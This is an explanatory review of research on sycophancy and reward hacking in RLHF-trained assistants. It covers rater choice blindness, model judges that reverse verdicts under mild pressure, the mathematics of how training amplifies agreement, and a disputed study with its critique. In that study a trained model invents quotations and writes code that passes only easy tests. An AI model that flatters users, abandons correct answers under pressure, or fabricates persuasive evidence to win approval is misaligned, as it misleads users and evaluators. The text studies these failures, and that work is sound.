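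An assistant can offer comfort without deciding who was right. Suppose a user left their sister out of a small party and has just learned that she is hurt. The assistant can say that upsetting someone close is painful and that wanting a small party is understandable. If it adds that the user did nothing wrong, it is making a judgment that needs reasons, including how the party looked to the sister. Without those reasons, validation becomes manipulative if the user mistakes it for an assessment. Omitting the sister's point of view can have the same effect as praising the user. In the live chats, the validating AI raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages.

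Another way to tell the difference is to ask whether the assistant would have said the same thing whatever the user had done. Sympathy can be unconditional because it isn't evidence about anyone's conduct, but approval is informative only if the assistant sometimes withholds it. The 11 models explicitly disapproved in just 3% of their answers to requests for advice, so a user who knew this would learn little from being told they had acted well.

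Most users probably don't notice when an AI is being sycophantic. In the live chats, 7% of participants who talked to the validating AI called it objective or unbiased in their written comments, compared with 8% for the disapproving one. Few people raised the subject, so this is weak evidence that they were fooled. But in the experiment that labelled answers as human or AI, validation had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. People can recognise sycophancy when a questionnaire asks about it, but they don't have one in front of them when they are deciding whether to apologise to someone. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes a questionnaire with separate scores for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, and people who used it gave far higher ratings to chatbots designed to be sycophantic.

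Whether a warm answer misleads also depends on what the user wanted, since someone who asks for comfort and gets it has not been misled. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people what support they would want with a personal problem. Respondents valued emotional support and recognition more from someone close than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Many users who ask an assistant whether they were wrong therefore probably want a real answer. An assistant can reasonably leave the sister's side of the story for later if the user is in tears and has nothing to decide that night. Leaving it out is no longer kind if the user is about to send her a message ending the relationship.

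## Raters who did not notice their choice had been switched

If raters hold their preferences loosely, a little praise or a confident tone could change them. Psychologists test how firmly people hold a choice by secretly switching it and seeing whether they object. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied this method to people comparing AI answers.

### The original card trick

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

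Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and no more than 26% when every suspicion they mentioned afterwards is counted. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked less alike. They explained choices they hadn't made in as much detail and with as much confidence as their real ones, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. Among those who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would have spotted such a switch.

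Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg later found it in moral opinions (*Lifting the Veil of Morality*, 2012), using a paper survey that secretly reversed two of each person's answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued for the opposite of their original answers.

### Switched answers in a rating task

Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They saw both answers side by side and chose the better one. After half of the choices, Wu showed them one answer alone on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked why they had chosen it. In four of these ten cases, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

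Participants objected to 18 of the 200 switches, or 9%. One rater chose an answer that said Lucifer's title of "morning star" came from a link with the planet Venus. The next page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

Such clear cases were a minority, as the table shows. Language models sorted the reasons, with a manual check.

| What raters wrote after a switch | Share of switches |
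|---|---|
| Said it was not the answer they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer on the page | 21% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had chosen | 34.5% |
| Wrote something too vague to match either answer | 35.5% |

Only the 21% clearly defended an answer they had rejected. The larger group, whose reasons fitted their original choice, did not notice the switch but evidently remembered what they had liked. They may have written their reasons from memory, without rereading the page.

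Some raters may also have noticed and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computer versions of the original experiment with 64 people, one with colour photographs and one with faces. Participants reported a little over half of the switches at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which pairs had been switched, participants picked out about two-thirds of the switches they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported switches, which is a sign of surprise. Some said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others took the switches to be part of the experiment. A few of the correct picks were probably guesses, especially with faces, where about a third of all picks were wrong.

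Wu's raters had similar reasons to say nothing, and as paid online workers they may not have wanted to seem difficult. Nine of them never objected to a switch but described it in a questionnaire at the end.

Raters in Wu's study did not object to 91% of the switches, but that figure is not an error rate for preference labels. The raters had already made their choice when the misleading page appeared, and an ordinary project would have recorded that choice correctly. Wu argues that raters who stay silent corrupt the training data whether or not they noticed the switch, which would be true if rating software really switched people's answers.

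Failure to notice the switch is better evidence that some of the judgments were weakly held. Grassi and colleagues found that people were less likely to report a switch when they had been less confident in their choice. Wu did not ask raters how confident they were, but found that their choices matched the original HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. This figure doesn't depend on the switching, and it suggests that the responses in many pairs were hard to choose between.

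The sample is small, and the 200 switches are not independent tests. All 18 objections came from 11 people, and the other 39 objected to none of their four switches. Professional raters who see both answers throughout might do better.

### Model judges under mild pressure

Wu also tested 15 language models as judges on 200 pairs from the same dataset. Each judge chose an answer and explained why, and Wu then replied in one of two ways.

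The calm reply thanked the judge for preferring the answer it had actually rejected. Nine of the 15 judges almost always corrected this false statement, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The task was easy because the judges could refer to their own earlier explanations. When Wu had them first give only a choice, without an explanation, four judges accepted the false statement significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

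The other reply described the judge's choice correctly but added, as mild social pressure, that Wu thought the other answer was much better and that the judge should reconsider. The median judge then gave up its preference 91% of the time. This figure covers 13 judges, because a coding error spoiled the condition for the other two. Most judges could therefore identify their own choice reliably and still abandon it when someone disagreed.

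Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were also consistent but open to persuasion as judges. When asked the same question again, the judges changed only 2 of 200 verdicts. When the researchers argued for the answer a judge had rejected, it reversed its verdict 49% of the time, and 74% when they said that experts disagreed with it. The judges' explanations after a reversal had little in common with their original ones.

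In a further test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict, so they often argued for the answer it had already picked. The judges still reversed 19% of the time, and they moved away from the recommended answer about as often as towards it. The judges seem to have reacted to being challenged rather than to the argument.

Newer models also change their verdicts when challenged, though less readily. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In most tasks, the models judged a single text, for example as safe or unsafe, and the researchers picked borderline cases. After one expression of mild doubt, the models changed 14% of their two-way verdicts. After ten turns of scripted objections, the rate ranged from 25% to 71%, depending on the model. More than half of the changes were away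 from the correct label.

In both studies, verdicts were least stable where judges had disagreed with each other before any pressure. Dutta and Moharir's judges reversed their verdicts 75% of the time on the 17 pairs they had disagreed about, compared with 43% on the rest.

Developers who use a model to label preference data normally ask it once and don't argue, so this kind of pressure does not corrupt their labels. The results matter more as a warning against relying on consistency to check a judge model, because one that gives the same verdict every time may still change it at the first objection.

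A judge's explanations also do not reliably reveal what influenced it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached irrelevant labels to answers, such as a date of 2025 or 1950. Model judges favoured the answers marked as new, but their explanations never mentioned the labels. People in the choice-blindness experiments also gave fluent reasons that could not have been the real ones. Asking raters for their reasons may therefore not reveal that praise or a confident tone swayed them.

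### Reward models trained on wrong labels

To test how much wrong labels would matter, Wu randomly swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in up to half of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, both small by current standards.

Wu measured the reward margin on separate test pairs, meaning the average score of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones. The margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, changed little. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels wrong and by 4.5 points with 30% wrong.

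The restaurant example shows why accuracy barely moved. If 30% of the labels on that pair were swapped at random, the warm answer's 73% share would fall to

0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.59

and its lead from 1 to about 0.37. It would still be ahead, so a test that only checks which answer scores higher would find nothing wrong. With unlimited data, random swaps would never reverse the order until they reached 50%.

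A reward model can rank answers well even when their scores differ only slightly, so a halved margin does not necessarily make the rankings worse. But real data are limited, and the rankings did get worse. Wu used each smaller-margin model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to 200 prompts, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. The improvement over a random pick shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and it disappeared at 50%. The corrupted models' own scores kept rising with the number of answers available, so a developer looking only at those scores would have seen an apparent improvement.

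This test can't reveal surface cues that raters already favoured, because it used the unaltered labels as the standard of quality. But one surface cue, answer length, became more important. Its correlation with the answer's score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them wrong.

### Why close pairs matter

Wu then swapped 30% of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the large-margin pairs left most of the reward signal intact, but swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. The smaller model's rankings differed from those of its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin swaps, compared with 23% after the large-margin swaps.

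This result is surprising because a wrong label on a clear pair contradicts much more of what a reward model learns elsewhere, and so should do more damage. It is hard to interpret because Wu does not explain how the margins used to sort the pairs were calculated. Wu also reversed every label in the close group, whereas raters with no real preference would get only about half wrong.

Raters who share a liking for a surface cue could come closer to that consistent reversal. In the earlier calculation, where the worse answer had the more appealing style, raters picked the better answer 73% of the time in a clear pair and 31% in a close one. Without the difference in style, the figures would be 88% and 55%, so the cue changes the majority only in the close pair. If the worse answer has the cue in many close pairs, most labels for those pairs will wrongly favor the answer with the cue. A reward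 model can learn the cue from such labels, which it could not do from random labels.

Wu's experiments make this possibility more worrying, but they don't show that it happens. Wu did not vary praise, confidence or warmth, so we don't know whether any of them influenced the original choices. A weakly held judgment could also depend on the order of the answers, their length or the rater's mood. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that distressing work makes raters favour validating answers, but it has no data from preference raters. Even the link between close pairs and missed switches comes from the model judges, and Wu counted a judge's preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label.

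### Labels with no preference behind them

Some labels may record no preference at all. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often have no opinion about an answer and give a rating because the task requires one. Survey researchers have known about this problem since the 1960s, when people who were asked the same political question months apart gave almost random answers.

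Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who had scored the same or very similar content more than once, on scales from 0 to 100. One rater gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 and later 54. The second rater probably had an opinion each time but formed it on the spot, perhaps first seeing the reply as balanced and later as evasive. Model judges can shift in a similar way. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that model judges applied different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question, and that fixing the criteria in advance reduced this.

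Inconsistent raters also changed the overall results. In a dataset where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of raters gave scores 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Those reversals don't prove that the original verdicts were wrong. A rater who scores every alarming prompt 100 is consistent, so removing inconsistent raters may favour severe raters over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. They argue that carelessness doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, because raters who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. They accept that people probably have real preferences when one answer is clearly better.

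All of these data are scores for single items, so absolute scoring doesn't guarantee that a rater has an opinion to record, but it can make the lack of one easier to see. Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting are obviously unreliable, while a single choice between two greetings would look like any other preference.

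## How training enlarges a small labelling bias

The raters in Anthropic's comparisons favoured agreement only slightly, which would matter little if the trained assistant had the same slight bias. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training makes the bias larger. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and sort the answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

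### How training reweights a model's answers

Reinforcement learning usually has two aims, which are to raise the average reward and to keep the policy close to the original one. Shapira and colleagues write this as maximising

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the original policy

where β is the optimisation strength. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the trained policy's answers.

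At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That is only possible if reward − (1/β) × log(new probability / old probability) is the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, training makes it 2.7 times as likely relative to the other at strength 1, and 148 times at strength 5.

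To see what happens to agreement, let *p* be the share of the original model's answers that agree with the false belief. Let *M*₁ be the average of exp(β × reward) among agreeing answers, and *M*₀ the same average among correcting ones. After training,

agreement rate = *pM*₁ / (*pM*₁ + (1 − *p*)*M*₀)

This is higher than *p* exactly when *M*₁ is larger than *M*₀. So agreement becomes more common exactly when the original model's agreeing answers have higher exponential reward, on average, than its other answers. The same holds for any other feature of an answer, such as praise or a confident tone.

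When β is small, exp(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, so the effect of training depends only on average rewards. Weak training therefore increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones (a positive reward gap).

### How raters' choices set the reward gap

With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. If raters pick an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time, the difference is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. The reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers is the average of these log-odds over all such pairs, weighted by how often the original model gives each answer.

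Agreeing answers can win most of these pairs and still have the lower average score. Suppose nine in ten of the agreeing answers about the restaurant accept the 30% return in a sensible tone, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The tenth also tells the user to borrow money and invest that too, and raters prefer it only 1% of the time. Raters then pick the agreeing answer in 54% of pairs overall, but the reward gap is

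0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.09

because a heavy defeat has very negative log-odds.

A negative gap guarantees that weak training reduces agreement, but stronger training can still increase it. In this example, if the original model agrees 30% of the time, agreement falls slightly at training strengths below about 0.1. At strength 1 it rises to 37%, because training removes the reckless answers and favours the plausible ones.

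There may also be no set of scores that fits raters' preferences, for instance if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap can then have the opposite sign to the average log-odds. They also give a limit on when this can happen. If the average log-odds are 0.405 and all the preference rates are between 10% and 90%, the gap must be positive when the reward model's predicted rates are wrong by less than 3.6 percentage points on average.

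### A worked example

Suppose raters pick an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time, whichever two answers they see. Every agreeing answer then scores 0.405 more than every correcting one. Suppose also that the original model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time. Training at strength 1 multiplies the weight on agreeing answers by 1.5, from 0.30 to 0.45, and leaves the weight on correcting answers at 0.70. The new agreement rate is 0.45/1.15, or 39%. The table also shows a model that agrees only 1% of the time before training.

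| | Model that agreed 30% of the time | Model that agreed 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 | 39% | 1.5% |
| Strength 2 | 49% | 2.2% |
| Strength 5 | 76% | 7.1% |
| Best-of-4 | 76% | 3.9% |

At high strengths, training gives the model a stronger preference for agreement than the raters have. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree 60% of the time after training at strength 1, which is how often the raters preferred agreement. At strength 5, it would agree 88% of the time.

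Best-of-4 returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the four answers agrees, which has probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The method uses only the order of the scores, so the result would be the same if raters picked the agreeing answer 51% of the time. This assumes that every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one. If scores within each group followed a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1.3, the same average gap would raise agreement only to about 37%.

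A model that already gives the same answer almost every time barely shifts, because training can only reweight answers the model might give. The change in agreement is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for the first model and about 0.01 for the second. Teaching a model the facts well enough that it rarely repeats a false belief therefore gives some protection against biased rewards. This protection weakens as training gets stronger, and at strength 5 the second model agrees seven times as often as it did before training.

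### Rare but persuasive answers

Hard training depends more on the best-scoring answers than on the average ones. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few very high scores reverse the direction of the change, and a version of it shows how hard training could favour manipulation. Suppose the original model again agrees 30% of the time. Every correction scores 1, the 1% of agreeing answers that are unusually persuasive score 5, and the other agreeing answers score 0. The average agreeing answer then scores only 0.05, so the reward gap is −0.95.

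At strength 0.5, agreement falls to 22%. At strength 2, it rises to 93%, and almost all of the agreeing answers are the persuasive kind. A developer who tested only mild optimisation would conclude that this reward model discourages agreement.

Sharma and colleagues searched for answers like these among 4,096 deceptive answers per misconception. The chosen answers won some comparisons with corrections, but far fewer than the 98% that a 4-point lead implies, so the numbers here are more extreme than any they measured.

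### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap with questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests, in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

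The reward gap was positive on about 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, and weak training against them should make a policy agree less on those prompts.

An average over all prompts could hide opposite changes in different groups. Suppose the gap is +0.405 on 35% of prompts and −0.405 on the other 65%, and the original model agrees 30% of the time in both groups. At strength 5, agreement rises to 76% in the first group and falls to 5% in the second, but the overall rate is still 30%.

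The measured share is uncertain because the two instructions may have changed more than agreement. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone, and an answer that supports the user may also sound more encouraging or more assertive. Reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt, so a hedged correction could have scored lower than the agreeing answer for that reason. Some prompts also fit the theory badly. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not really a false belief.

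The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model, without telling it to agree with users or correct them. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others, as predicted. Since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers, the test mainly shows that the instructed answers were a fair stand-in for natural ones. A version of the second model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with users more often than the original. This supports the theory less strongly, because the researchers compared two existing models and did not vary the reward gap in training.

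Shapira and colleagues suspect that the gap is larger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test this.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Training on preferences can also increase sycophancy when the preferred answers are no more agreeable than the rejected ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. When the researchers objected to its correct answers to factual questions, the model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimisation and 32% afterwards.

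For about half of the training pairs, OLMo 3's developers took the chosen answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model. They assumed the large model's answer would be better, without asking raters to compare the two. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in when a user objected. When Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on these pairs alone, it gave in 35% of the time. When they swapped the chosen and rejected answers, the rate was 0.6%.

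A model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that answer was chosen 10.6% of the time. By that measure the data favoured correction, yet the trained model became more sycophantic.

This limits how much anyone can predict from raters' choices. The reweighting formula can still describe what training did to OLMo 3, because direct preference optimisation has an implicit reward. But almost none of the training conversations contained a user objecting to a correct answer, so almost no comparisons directly set the reward for that situation. OLMo 3 generalised from other differences between the two Qwen models, and an audit of how often the chosen answers agree with the user would have missed this effect.

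Six other training methods increased sycophancy at least as much. One of them, KTO, learns from answers individually labelled good or bad, so the effect doesn't require paired labels. Training only on the chosen answers produced less than half the increase, which suggests that much of the effect came from the contrast with the rejected answers.

Yang and colleagues found a direction in the same model's internal activity that corresponded to agreeing with users. In the model's data, the chosen answers scored higher on this direction than the rejected ones, as they did for the two other model families in the study. This could be the signal that the judge missed in the text. But the data that scored highest also contained many words such as "glad" and "pleased", so the direction may partly track a cheerful tone.

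The size of the increase depends heavily on the test. With maths and medical questions, Yang and colleagues found that direct preference optimisation raised OLMo 3's rate of abandoning correct answers only from 60.5% to 63.8%. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes some of the conflict in this literature to measuring how often a model changes its answer. That rate depends both on how far the user's claim moves the model and on how firmly the model held its answer, and training after the first stage changes firmness far more. Firmness also matters in the theory, where the same reward gap moves an unsure model much further than a sure one.

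Later training can reduce sycophancy as well as increase it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that sycophancy fell roughly tenfold between Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3, two 70-billion-parameter models that differ only in their later training. It also reports that sycophancy rose 3.6-fold when direct preference optimisation turned Mistral 7B into Zephyr 7B.

### Where reward models exaggerate human preferences

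The theory assumes the reward model reproduces raters' preferences. If it exaggerates them, the bias grows before the policy has changed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one feature, then rewrite the results to remove it, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models.

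People preferred the version with more jargon 21% of the time, while the reward models preferred it 47.5% of the time. People preferred longer answers 34% of the time, and the reward models 60%. The reward models also preferred vague answers much more often than people did, which is worrying because a vague claim is hard to prove wrong.

For sycophancy, by contrast, people preferred the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models preferred it slightly less often. Three general-purpose models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with such judges could therefore introduce a stronger bias than the one they wanted to avoid.

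However, these reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs, so the models often favored agreeable answers on different questions than people did. The edits also tested a mild kind of sycophancy, because GPT-4o validated the user's view and mirrored their language but did not have to endorse a clear factual error.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the other biases to the training data. When only one answer in a pair used jargon, the label favoured that answer 54% of the time. In ordinary data, jargon may come with real expertise. People reading two versions of the same answer could see that the jargon added nothing, but a reward model that had learned to treat jargon as a sign of quality would still reward it.

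The researchers tried to break this link with edited training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected answer and kept the label, so the reward model trained on examples in which the answer with the feature was rejected. With 500 to 1,000 edited pairs per feature, the model's preference for jargon fell by 26 percentage points, for vagueness by 30 and for length by 15. Its disagreement with people fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

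The method did not clearly help with sycophancy. The reward models' preference for agreeable answers fell by 8 points, but their disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. With 100 pairs, both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the rise as overcorrection, because the reward models already favoured agreement less than people did. But if people's choices reward flattery, a reward model should disagree with them, so disagreement is a poor measure of success. The researchers did not train a policy with the edited reward models, so we don't know how much the change would affect an assistant's answers.

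### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward during training instead of the labels. For prompts with a false belief, they subtract a penalty from every agreeing answer:

penalty = (1/β) × log(*M*₁/*M*₀), or zero if this is negative

In the worked example, the penalty is 0.405 at every strength, which makes the two groups' scores equal and keeps agreement at 30%. Among all policies that agree no more often than the original, the policy trained with this penalty is closest to the one ordinary training would produce. The researchers prove this mathematically but did not train a model with the penalty. A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a single penalty that stops agreement from rising on average, though agreement could still rise on some prompts.

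The penalty limits how often a model agrees with false beliefs, but not how persuasively it does so. In the earlier example with rare persuasive answers, a penalty of 1.7 would keep agreement at 30% at strength 2. But the penalty lowers the score of every agreeing answer equally, so training would still favour the persuasive ones, and their share of agreeing answers would grow from 1% to more than 99%.

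A developer also needs to know when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it, because penalizing all agreement would discourage correct answers too.

Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to score each answer for sycophancy based on a reward model's internal activity. They trained the probe on about 400 labelled examples. Using only examples based on opinions would have trained it to penalise any agreement, so they added questions in which the user was sometimes right.

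They then asked a model to comment on poems that the user said they liked or disliked, and used best-of-N to choose among up to 32 comments. With the original UltraRM, a reward model trained on human and AI preferences, the comments followed the user's opinion more closely as N grew, but with the penalty added, they followed it less closely. Another reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further. Starling-RM was trained only on AI preferences, but it was also smaller, so the source of its labels may not explain the difference.

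The result is encouraging but narrow. Some of the probe's training examples were comments on other poems, and the neutral ones were labelled non-sycophantic, so the penalty may have worked partly by making the feedback blander. Papadatos and Freedman left the question of how much the penalty reduces overall performance for future work.

Harder optimisation would also increase the share of agreeing answers that the detector misses. Suppose that in the worked example the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten, perhaps because the answer accepts the false belief without saying so. Those answers would not receive the penalty of 0.405. At strength 5, agreement would rise from 30% to 42%, and the detector would miss nearly half of the agreeing answers.

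## The disputed experiment on whether RLHF teaches models to mislead

Training could in theory favour the few wrong answers that persuade best, but only an experiment with people can show whether the trained model fools anyone. Sharma and colleagues tested people on answers from a model instructed to deceive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave no such instructions and measured how often people accepted wrong answers before and after training. The paper appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A year later, ICLR published a critique that blamed much of the result on faults in the training code.

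### Reading and programming under time limits

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story or article and argued for its choice. The wrong answer was the one that had attracted the most votes from earlier readers. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem. Problems had 34 tests on average.

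Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train both models, which each had about 7 billion parameters and had already been trained on example answers. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of single answers, each with its argument, and the other on 38,716 paired votes from Chatbot Arena.

For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers used a rule that imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63) and higher than that between true correctness and human verdicts (0.49).

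People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which version of the model had written them. In the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the full text. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

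### More approval without more correct answers

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose in all of them. The table's last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Mistaken verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
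| Reading, judgments of single answers | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, paired votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the reward from single judgments, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They probably also became more likely to reject correct answers. If about half the answers were correct both before and after training, the increases in approval and error rates imply that the share of correct answers evaluators accepted fell by roughly 10 percentage points.

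The paired format made no visible difference. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points with the reward model based on single judgments and by 23.5 with the one based on paired votes. The two reward models also differed in their raters and prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that pairs are especially harmful.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model's training, so a few careless evaluators do not explain the results. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

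Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than before. The flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seem to have caused the problem.

### Invented quotations and programs that pass easy tests

On a question about open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with invented quotations, including one that put the benefit to the US economy at $16 billion a year. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

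The model had also invented evidence before training, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. Evaluators found the evidence it invented after training more convincing. Before training, the model had also sometimes begun by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its logical errors were harder to see and its arguments were more consistent, which removed a sign that had helped evaluators catch mistakes.

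Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator's tests found errors only in the original model's program. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators couldn't follow the logic and had to rely on tests.

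An invented quotation fits the definition of manipulation better than praise or a warm tone, because a reader who accepts it doesn't know the evidence is fake. The programs are a less clear case because evaluators reasoned sensibly from their test results, but their tests were too easy.

### The story that the reward model never saw

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) began as a plan to build on the experiment. When they reran the reading task with paired votes, they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then found two faults in the code.

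First, the reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The original paper's appendix lists these inputs, but readers could easily have missed the problem because the list also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive part of it.

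Second, the model in training saw only about the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of texts that averaged about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

If the model correctly answered every question it had the text to answer and guessed on the others, it would be right only about 56% or 57% of the time. Its accuracy therefore couldn't improve much, whatever the reward. The model also had to defend answers about pages it had never seen, which makes its invented quotations less surprising.

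The programming task had milder versions of the second fault. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which would partly explain why the programs were hard to read.

### The corrected rerun

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both models. Llama 2 could not take in the longest texts, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%. The reward rose too, so the model was now getting it at least partly by answering correctly.

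To find out which change mattered, they ran the new model and prompts with the faults put back. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the full story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition there was no reward hacking. This conflicts with their claim that the two faults entirely explain the reward hacking in the original. The older model or prompts must have contributed, and they did not test which.

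Their definition also leaves out part of the original concern. Wen and colleagues worried about approval rising while correctness stayed flat, and a model can become more persuasive even if its accuracy stays near chance.

Besides the missing story, the corrected reward model received instructions to decide whether the answer was correct and to distrust quotations that did not match the story word for word. People voting on Chatbot Arena have no such quotation check. The rerun therefore shows that a well-informed reward can teach a model to answer correctly, but not that ordinary paired votes would do so.

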